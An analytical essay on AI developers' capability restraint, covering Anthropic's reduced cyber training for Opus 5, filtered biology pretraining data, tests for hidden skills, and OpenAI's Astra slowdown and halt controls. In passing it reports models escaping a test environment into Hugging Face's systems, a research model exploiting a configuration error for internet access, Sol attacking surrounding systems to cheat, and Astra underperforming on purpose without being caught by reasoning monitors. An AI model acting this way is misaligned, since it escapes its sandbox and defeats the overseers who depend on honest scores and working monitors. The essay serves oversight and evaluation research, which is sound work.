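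| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. The OSS-Fuzz rows support this well. The Firefox rows are weaker evidence about finding flaws, because that test supplies the crashes, but Opus 5 got partway about as often as Mythos 5 and finished much less often. Opus 5 also trailed on CyScenarioBench, though Anthropic used only nine scenarios.

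On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*. Mythos 5 apparently makes better use of the extra time, as Mythos Preview did compared with Opus 4.6.

AISI found a smaller gap. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and, in findings that Anthropic reproduced word for word, judged that it "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". On a company network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed all 32 steps of the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. In the spring, The Decoder had reported that Opus 4.6, then the second-best model, completed an average of 16 steps. On a network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it was less consistent than the Mythos models and completed fewer steps on average. On an industrial control system,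 it did better on average than Mythos 5 and worse than Mythos Preview.

Leaving out cyber training made little visible difference on weakly defended networks. These networks contain old software, reused passwords and configuration errors, and nobody responds when an attack sets off an alarm. An attacker can get far into such a network without advanced exploit development, the skill in which Opus 5 lags.

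Anthropic's short summaries of its later models give little evidence of whether its practice changed. The summaries, published in its Transparency Hub, describe the training of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in general terms and don't mention reducing or omitting cyber skill (Anthropic, 2026). The hub also reports tests of 61 harmful coding requests, each run ten times, in which Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time and the larger Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. These refusal rates measure safeguards rather than skill. The summaries are too brief for the omission to show that Anthropic abandoned capability restraint, but they don't commit the company to continuing it either.

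### Can a skill be held back while coding improves?

The case against this approach is strong. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5, eight weeks later, produced 99. Blanco reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April, produced 56 in the same number of attempts. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a developer can leave out every security exercise and still, within four months, release a model that beats the withheld one on this test.

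Some evidence, however, suggests that the last stage of an attack, in which the model turns a controllable crash into reliable control of a machine, is partly separable from coding ability. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close in general ability. Each did better on three of six tasks that Anthropic uses to measure skill at AI research, which involve a lot of difficult programming. Yet Mythos 5 finished far more exploits. Finding flaws seems much harder to separate from coding ability.

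The cause of that gap is unclear. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on security tasks and Opus 5 on none, that difference may explain it. But Anthropic has described the cyber skill of the earlier Mythos Preview as a by-product of general improvement. If the same is true of Mythos 5, neither model had targeted training, and something else must explain the gap. One possibility is model size, which thezvi gives as the reason Mythos Preview beat the trend in general ability.

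It is also unclear what counts as a "cybersecurity task". A company could train a model to diagnose memory errors in old C programs, classify the work as software engineering, and truthfully say that it had not deliberately trained the model on security.

### A test for missing skill

An outsider who has only published scores can still ask whether a model is worse at cyber tasks than its general ability would predict. The simplest method fits a straight line to the results of earlier models:

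cyber score = *a* + *b* × general capability + error

Here *b* is the number of cyber points that usually come with one more point of general capability, *a* sets the height of the line, and the error is the difference between a model's actual cyber score and the score the line predicts. The tester uses the new model's general capability to predict its cyber score, then subtracts the actual score from the prediction. A large shortfall would support a claim of deliberate reduction.

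Opus 4.7, for example, scored lower on CyberGym than its result on one of Anthropic's coding tests would predict. The test asks a model to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a machine can run. In the April card, Anthropic reported pass rates on the harder cases of 65.8% for Opus 4.6, 77.2% for Mythos Preview and 71.1% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 73.8% and 83.1% on CyberGym, so each extra point on the compiler test goes with about 0.82 points on CyberGym. At that rate, Opus 4.7 would have scored 78.1% on CyberGym, but it scored 73.1%, which is 5.0 points lower.

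That shortfall is weak evidence that Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's cyber skill. With the older score of 67% for Opus 4.6, it shrinks to 1.4 points. The same line predicts 89.7% for Mythos 5, which passed 85.3% of the compiler cases and scored 83.8% on CyberGym. That is a shortfall of 5.9 points, larger than Opus 4.7's, for a model that Anthropic offers to defenders because of its cyber skill. The most likely reason is that CyberGym scores level off near the top while a straight line keeps rising, so strong models fall short whether or not their developers limited their cyber skill.

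A line through two models also passes exactly through both. It leaves no errors, and so gives no idea of how far a model normally strays from the prediction. More models would provide one. Suppose that a researcher has five earlier models, evenly spaced in general capability, and that the new model is one step beyond the best of them. Suppose also that cyber scores typically stray from the line by 4 points, a modest assumption when a change of settings moved Opus 4.6 by 7. The margin of error for the prediction, at the usual 95% level, is

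margin = *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

In this formula, *s* is the typical error of 4 points and *n* is the number of earlier models. The last fraction grows as the new model's capability, *x*₀, moves away from the average of the earlier ones, *x̄*. The multiplier *t*, which is 3.18 for five models, accounts for estimating *s* from so few. The square root comes to 1.45, so the margin is about 18 points. A prediction of 78% would then have a range of 60% to 96%, so a score of 73% would be unremarkable.

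With thirty earlier models, the margin falls to just under 9 points, which is still too wide to distinguish a 5-point shortfall from random variation. Adding more models cannot bring it below about 8 points, because the new model's own score also varies by chance. Even a shortfall larger than the margin would show only that the model was unusual. A developer that had focused its training on spreadsheets and legal documents would get the same result without exercising any restraint.

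The best evidence would come from comparing the model with a second one trained in the same way but without the reduction. If the second model scored 78% on CyberGym and the reduced model 73%, the difference would be about three times the typical chance variation, so a single pair could be enough to detect it. Repeating the training a few times would give better evidence, because two models trained in the same way also differ a little. Training a second large model is expensive, but Anthropic already saves and tests snapshots during training. If it applied the reduction as a separate stage, it could publish cyber and ordinary coding scores from just before and just after that stage at little extra cost.

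Without a twin, outsiders would need about five reduced models to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point effect, under the assumptions above and ignoring any uncertainty in the line itself. The tests would have to be unsaturated and run with the same settings. They should include skills that the developer had no reason to suppress, such as web search, to show how often scores dip by accident. Anthropic now publishes scores on a general capability index for some models, such as 169.12 for Opus 5.5 and 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5, which would measure general ability better than one compiler test. The developer should also say before testing which models it has reduced and by how much. Otherwise it could see a disappointing cyber score and then attribute it to restraint. Anthropic could do this without revealing its method by publishing a hash of the plan, as it did for unpatched flaws in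 April.

### What defenders lose

Any real reduction in cyber skill also hurts defenders, who use working exploits to decide which flaws to repair first. The Cyber Verification Program can lift the filters for them but cannot restore a skill that Anthropic has trained out of the model.

Anthropic addresses this by giving vetted defenders a stronger model. This works well for the large companies in Project Glasswing, which lose nothing when the public model is weaker. It works less well for a volunteer who maintains a small library, or for an organisation that has not applied for access before it is attacked. thezvi mentions that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reportedly tried to respond to an incident with the ordinary commercial version of Claude because it had not obtained an exemption. If this can happen to a company at the centre of the AI industry, it will happen to many smaller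 ones.

The objection applies less to Opus 5, because the abilities it lacks are mostly the ones defenders need least. It finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5, and its filters let users search source code for them, so a team can find and fix most problems in its own code without building a polished attack. thezvi points out that blocking searches of compiled programs favours companies that release only compiled code, since outsiders can't use the model to inspect their products.

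Attackers can also use the flaw-finding skill, so Anthropic still depends on filters. A detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic reports that one outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to break through and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts written specifically for that task. A second firm, 10a Labs, completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none in 150 attempts per task. These results are encouraging, but the efforts were fairly small, and a determined criminal group could spend far longer. If such a group broke through, the missing cyber training would offer limited protection, because the model behind the filters built 99 complete exploits in 410 attempts.

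## Filtered training data in biology: testing whether a capability is absent

Opus 5 became good at finding software flaws although Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on security tasks. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to leave out. Much of it consists of specific facts and laboratory methods found in a small share of training documents, which a developer can try to remove before pretraining. Researchers have also tested this form of restraint by training pairs of models in the same way, one with the material and one without, a comparison that was missing for Opus 4.7's reduced cyber skill.

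### Training a model without the material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public experiment. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the British institute AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

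The filter had up to two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary science, and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, which is too little to be a good reason not to filter.

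O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing among the four options should give 25%, but always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so a model can do well while knowing little. The team made two stricter versions. One kept only questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

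The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second version. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some advantage over guessing, which may have come from test-taking tricks. The team saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, even though the filter removed about 8% of the documents, many of them presumably harmless.

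However, these models were small and far from the best of their size. The team stopped training once they could score 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology questions. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to later work.

### Anthropic's experiment and its successors

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried something similar with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the company removed those above a threshold. The researchers then trained pairs of models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in the tests of ordinary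 ability.

Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. That part fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is larger than the stated margins of error, 0.4 points on each score, but two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. A company could correctly report the result as a reduction of either a third or three points, whichever suited it. The study also shows that a filter's accuracy on sample documents is a poor guide to its effect. The most accurate classifier needed too much computing to run on everything, so Anthropic used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The models' hazardous knowledge then went up slightly. The sample documents were written by an AI model, and real web pages probably look different.

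A later study, *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method worked better than document filtering and preserved ability in related fields. The researchers estimated that, for models with 1.8 billion parameters, it slowed learning of the filtered subject 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. The result is encouraging, though the models were even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

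Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genetics, includes a task in which models generate viral gene sequences. The largest Evo 2 models had match scores of 26% to 27%, while guessing among DNA's four letters would give about 25%. These scores are consistent with the model never having learned the material, but the older Evo 1 models scored almost the same, so the task may be too hard for this family of models. To attribute the low scores to the missing genomes, a tester would need a second Evo 2 trained with them. O'Brien and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion because they had a second version of their model, trained with the material that was filtered out of the first.

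AI companies say much less about their commercial models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in an open-weight model's documentation that it had filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the pretraining data. On its *Deep Ignorance* page, EleutherAI complains that some companies mention filtering but none describe their methods. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter, "and who knows if they do it". A developer could claim to have filtered its data whether it removed a handful of documents or a tenth of the total.

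### From knowledge to danger

Even a genuine WMDP score measures only whether a model has certain facts. The Frontier Model Forum describes such tests as a quick way to compare a new model with one that its developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, the developer needs a test closer to what someone trying to cause harm would have to do.

The Virology Capabilities Test goes further, with questions about practical laboratory problems, some of which include images. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's biology tests, reports scores for two newer models, 57.4% for Mythos Preview and 48.3% for Opus 4.6, compared with 22.1% for the experts.

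The experts' low score shows how hard the questions are, but the test does not involve people using the model. Studies of "uplift" do, by giving one group access to a model, restricting another to the internet, and comparing the two groups' performance.

Access to language models makes a large difference to novices on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of such tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

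### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory found no such advantage. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

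For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given a goal for each task but had to find the method and choose the materials themselves. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was success at the three central tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The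 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight reduction and more than a doubling.

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in the laboratory in 2025, but it does little to rule out a smaller one. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

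### Why scores and trials disagree

One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill people learn by doing. A beginner can get instructions from a model on how to keep cells free of contamination, but may still need to watch somebody do it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Experts write the benchmark questions, and a question in precise technical language already contains much of what a novice would have to find out. Novices leave important details out of their own questions and often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices for this reason. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so their result is weak evidence about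 such people.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right materials and only 12 had completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

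Ill-prepared participants might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate for the whole group. But the recount weakens the claim that lack of practical skill will keep protecting the public. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. In a written exercise run by Anthropic (*Section 2*), people planning virology work with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's models are more than a year old, and its result should not reassure anyone about current ones.

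This disagreement also limits what the filtering experiments establish. They show that a model can lack the facts needed to answer a multiple-choice test. To show that filtering makes a model less useful to a dangerous person, researchers would have to give the filtered model to one group of novices and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to another, then compare the results.

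### Absent or hidden

A low score from a commercial model is harder to interpret than one from *Deep Ignorance*, because nobody outside the company knows what caused it. The model may never have learned the material, or later training may have taught it to withhold the material. The difference matters most if someone steals the model or the developer releases it openly.

Testers try to tell the two apart by training the model further. They give it a modest number of relevant examples and measure how quickly its score rises. A model that is learning a subject for the first time needs many examples, while one with a hidden skill may need very few. If the suspect model needs *N*ₛ examples to reach a chosen score, and a comparison model known to lack the skill needs *N*₀, the useful number is

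*r* = *N*ₛ / *N*₀

A ratio near 1 suggests that the skill was absent, and a ratio far below 1 suggests that it was hidden. For example, if the comparison model needed 10,000 examples and the suspect model needed 50, *r* would be 0.005, and the developer would need to explain the difference.

Studies of models that scientists have deliberately limited support this approach. The scientists know the skill is there, so they can check whether a test finds it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed this work and report that further training on a few examples is particularly effective at bringing out hidden abilities. Even the best methods for suppressing a skill after pretraining had withstood further training on only dozens or hundreds of examples.

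The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the later methods could withstand. Before any retraining, the two kinds of model had seemed about equally ignorant, so ordinary questions could not have shown which protection would better withstand it.

A second test is to train the model further on text that does not contain the skill. If the skill comes back, the model must already have had it. O'Brien and colleagues saw this happen in models whose knowledge had been suppressed, but not in models trained on filtered data.

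Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the text was roughly 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material than computing power. They point out that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the knowledge in them is fairly harmless.

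### Where further training misleads

The same obstacle affects honest testers. To find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, they would need good examples of that skill, and compiling those would itself be dangerous. They have to use harmless substitutes and hope the results carry over to the dangerous skill.

A model's score can also rise without any gain in dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by training some models on incorrect biology. These models often scored higher on the hazardous questions, even though false statements could not have taught them the correct facts. The team suspects that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. A tester who saw only the higher score might have wrongly concluded that the developer had hidden a capability.

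The result also depends on the comparison model. A more capable model generally learns from fewer examples, so *r* can fall well below 1 without any hidden skill. The fairest comparison is a filtered model of the same size and quality, but an outsider testing a leading company's best model is unlikely to have one. Even if further training fails to bring out the skill, a better method might succeed. Like ordinary capability tests, this test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, although the repeated failure of serious attempts to bring out the skill is much better evidence of its absence than bad answers alone.

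A model can show a skill that is absent from its parameters if the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. The user could look them up too, which limits the extra danger, but a model may be better than a novice at recognising and combining what it finds. A tester should therefore ask the questions both ways and report the two sets of results separately. A method that suppresses the topic after pretraining helped the filtered models resist this kind of prompting, though no combination of defences held against every attack the team tried.

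O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise scientific knowledge because few documents contain it, but works less well against tendencies such as producing abusive text. By the same reasoning, it would probably do little to reduce a model's skill at finding software flaws.

### Open models and company interfaces

Outsiders can check the results of *Deep Ignorance* more easily than most claims of restraint, because they can download the models, including the one trained on unfiltered data, and repeat the tests. EleutherAI also published its filtering code and the training data, but withheld the text it had removed.

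Outsiders can check only part of the claim about OpenAI's open-weight model. They can retrain it and see how fast hazardous knowledge appears, but they can't see what OpenAI removed or compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. Slow recovery would support the claim that the knowledge was missing, and fast recovery would count against it, but even slow recovery would not show that filtering was the cause.

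A company interface allows much less.

| What a tester wants to do | Open-weight model | Ordinary access through a company's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Be sure which model answers | Yes | Only if the company discloses it |
| Ask questions with no filter in the way | Yes | No |
| Measure how probable the model finds any given answer | Yes | Usually not |
| Retrain the model and watch its score | Yes | Only where the company permits it |
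| Compare it with an unfiltered twin | Only if the developer releases one | No |
| Inspect the training data | Only if the developer publishes it | No |

R&D World reports that Fable 5.1 passes flagged questions about life-science research to Opus 5. A tester who asks Fable a series of biology questions may therefore be measuring two models without knowing which one gave each answer. Poor answers would be weak evidence about what Fable, the stronger model, can do.

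The product's apparent skill can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that made these switches to a weaker model about 85% less frequent, mainly so that harmless questions would get better answers. An outsider who tested Fable 5 before and after the update might have thought Anthropic had taught it more biology.

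Anthropic does not claim that its models lack the knowledge, and treats them as able to help with known weapons. But a developer that falsely claimed to have filtered its training data could produce the same poor answers as a filtered model by passing questions to a weaker model or training the main one to answer badly. Outsiders with access only to the interface could not easily distinguish either method from a real lack of knowledge.

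Retraining could expose the deception without requiring the company to release its model. The company could let evaluators with staff-level access retrain a copy on its own machines and publish how the score rose with each additional batch of examples. It could also train a pair of smaller models, one with the filter and one without, and let the evaluators test both. Chen and colleagues have already trained such pairs at Anthropic, but they left testing how well the filtered models withstand retraining to future work.

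## OpenAI's Astra: development slowed at a risk threshold

When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it had a safety policy that sets out what the company must do once a model reaches a given level of cyber skill. No written rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A published rule should make restraint easier to check, since anyone can compare the company's actions with its promises, but this one let OpenAI decide how much work to stop and when to resume it.

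### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of cyber capability.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
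| Duties during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level, then keep sufficient safeguards in place throughout |
| Duties before release | Strong safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

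The Critical duties start during development because a model this skilled is dangerous even before public release. For example, it could break into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, and OpenAI can then resume work without the agreement of anyone outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

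### From a breach in July to a release in September

OpenAI stopped some work before it announced any doubts about Astra. In July, other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by stopping some research uses of its strongest models, then deciding job by job what could safely resume.

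On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, citing a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

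On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still on hold. It resumed that run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. Another pause followed later that month.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Jobs that OpenAI had checked and cleared |
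| Two weeks after the breach, exact dates unpublished | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Not fully stated |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra work that did |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Not fully stated |

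The framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development", but the company let some Astra work continue. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, so the duty to halt did not apply and it was doing more than required. It could also argue that its stricter controls already met the framework's standard. Both defences are plausible, but OpenAI's August and September announcements give no date on which it finished specifying standards for Critical models, so an outsider can't tell whether it followed its own rule.

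The reason for the two-week pause is also not entirely clear. On 18 August OpenAI presented it as a response to both the breach and the doubts about Astra, but on 1 September it wrote that the pause had followed the breach. If the two weeks began when OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, they ended around 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Any company whose test environment had just leaked would need to stop some work to repair it, so this pause is only modest evidence of voluntary restraint.

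The hold on the largest training run is better evidence. OpenAI said it wanted more proof that its models behaved as intended before going ahead, which is a stricter condition than fixing the machines. However, the run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not necessarily delay the version that went on sale. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it.

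### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final rating and a short account of the evidence, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating at release. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence because the model may have memorised answers. OpenAI's newer version of the test, with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, gave stronger evidence. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws, which it could not have memorised.

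Experts also led tests against hardened software. Astra built a complete attack on a browser. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic's Firefox test lacked this sandbox defence. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control.

These results show the kind of skill that the definition describes, but not the breadth it requires. To count as Critical on this kind of evidence, a model must produce exploits for "many" well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, named neither, and did not explain how much the experts guided the work. It may have had more evidence than it published, or chosen the higher rating to be safe. If it overrated Astra, the mistake led to more protection.

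OpenAI produced the benchmark results using the access it gives approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so an ordinary customer could not have checked them. It planned to give advanced cyber access to a small group of testers first, then expand it through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI also said in its 1 September announcement that it believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release Astra. In one set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have had to get past separate filters. OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

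Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It warned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, and cited evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. These caveats matter because the case for releasing Astra rested partly on its good behaviour in tests.

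### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

By acting on doubt alone, OpenAI put the burden of proof on safety, which makes sense when test scores are only lower bounds. The approach is also easy to defend on cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is Critical, *L* the average loss from treating a Critical model as an ordinary one, and *D* the cost of taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Precautions are worthwhile when

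*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose that a delay would cost $2 billion and that treating a Critical model as ordinary would cause $200 billion in damage on average. The company should delay if the probability that the model is Critical is above about 1%. OpenAI published no such probability. Read literally, "cannot rule out" covers any probability above zero, so outsiders can't tell from it how worried the company was or how strong the evidence must be next time.

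OpenAI used a looser standard to decide when to go ahead. Doubt about the model was enough for the company to stop some of the work in August, but it released the model in September once it believed the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI did not claim to have ruled out a failure of those safeguards, and it could not have done so. Requiring that would prevent the release of any strong model and deprive defenders of a useful tool. But a company can decide in advance what counts as good enough, such as how long an outside team must attack the safeguards without a serious success. OpenAI published no numerical test like this when it announced the slowdown, so outsiders could not check whether Astra had passed.

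The framework relies on the judgement of the staff who assess catastrophic risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this group, its preparedness team, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement.

Future models may make such doubts harder to settle. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that this happened under adversarial conditions, and it had not found Astra more inclined than Sol to break safety rules. Still, a low score from a model that can do this is poor evidence that it lacks the skill being tested. Under the framework, evaluators should use methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or assume a cautious upper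 limit on the model's ability. If monitors keep getting worse at detecting deliberate underperformance, OpenAI will have to assume the upper limit more often.

### The September pause and the November controls

On 20 September, 17 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company fixed the error and ended the pause on 1 October. It disclosed a cause and both dates for this pause, more than it disclosed about the two-week pause in the summer.

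OpenAI kept working on its products during the pause in training, so someone watching only those products would have seen no sign of the pause. On 22 September the company added information about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. A week later it added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

During the same period, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the documentation may fall well short of what aviation requires.

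OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, grouped the company's controls into three stages: research, use by employees and release to outside users. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider group. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests its behaviour and checks whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. These checks address a weakness in restraint that covers only public release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, which its staff used for weeks before the company announced it. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, and the outside parties that test its strongest models do not control whether a model moves to the next stage.

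OpenAI also built a central system for halting research jobs. *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including the practice runs used in reinforcement learning. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. If the system fails, the models stop rather than continue unsupervised.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the pause. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they could not. A problem could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone paused the job. By November, OpenAI had made the pause automatic when a model reached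 the internet, which removes that delay for one of the most dangerous failures.

None of these controls commits OpenAI to avoid training models in cyber skills. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model trained specifically to find exploitable flaws for defenders. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both have Critical cyber ratings. The framework has no cyber level above Critical, so once OpenAI accepts its safeguards for such models, further gains in this skill will not cross a new threshold. The framework's rules can still delay a release, and the company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its safety standards.

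### What outsiders could confirm

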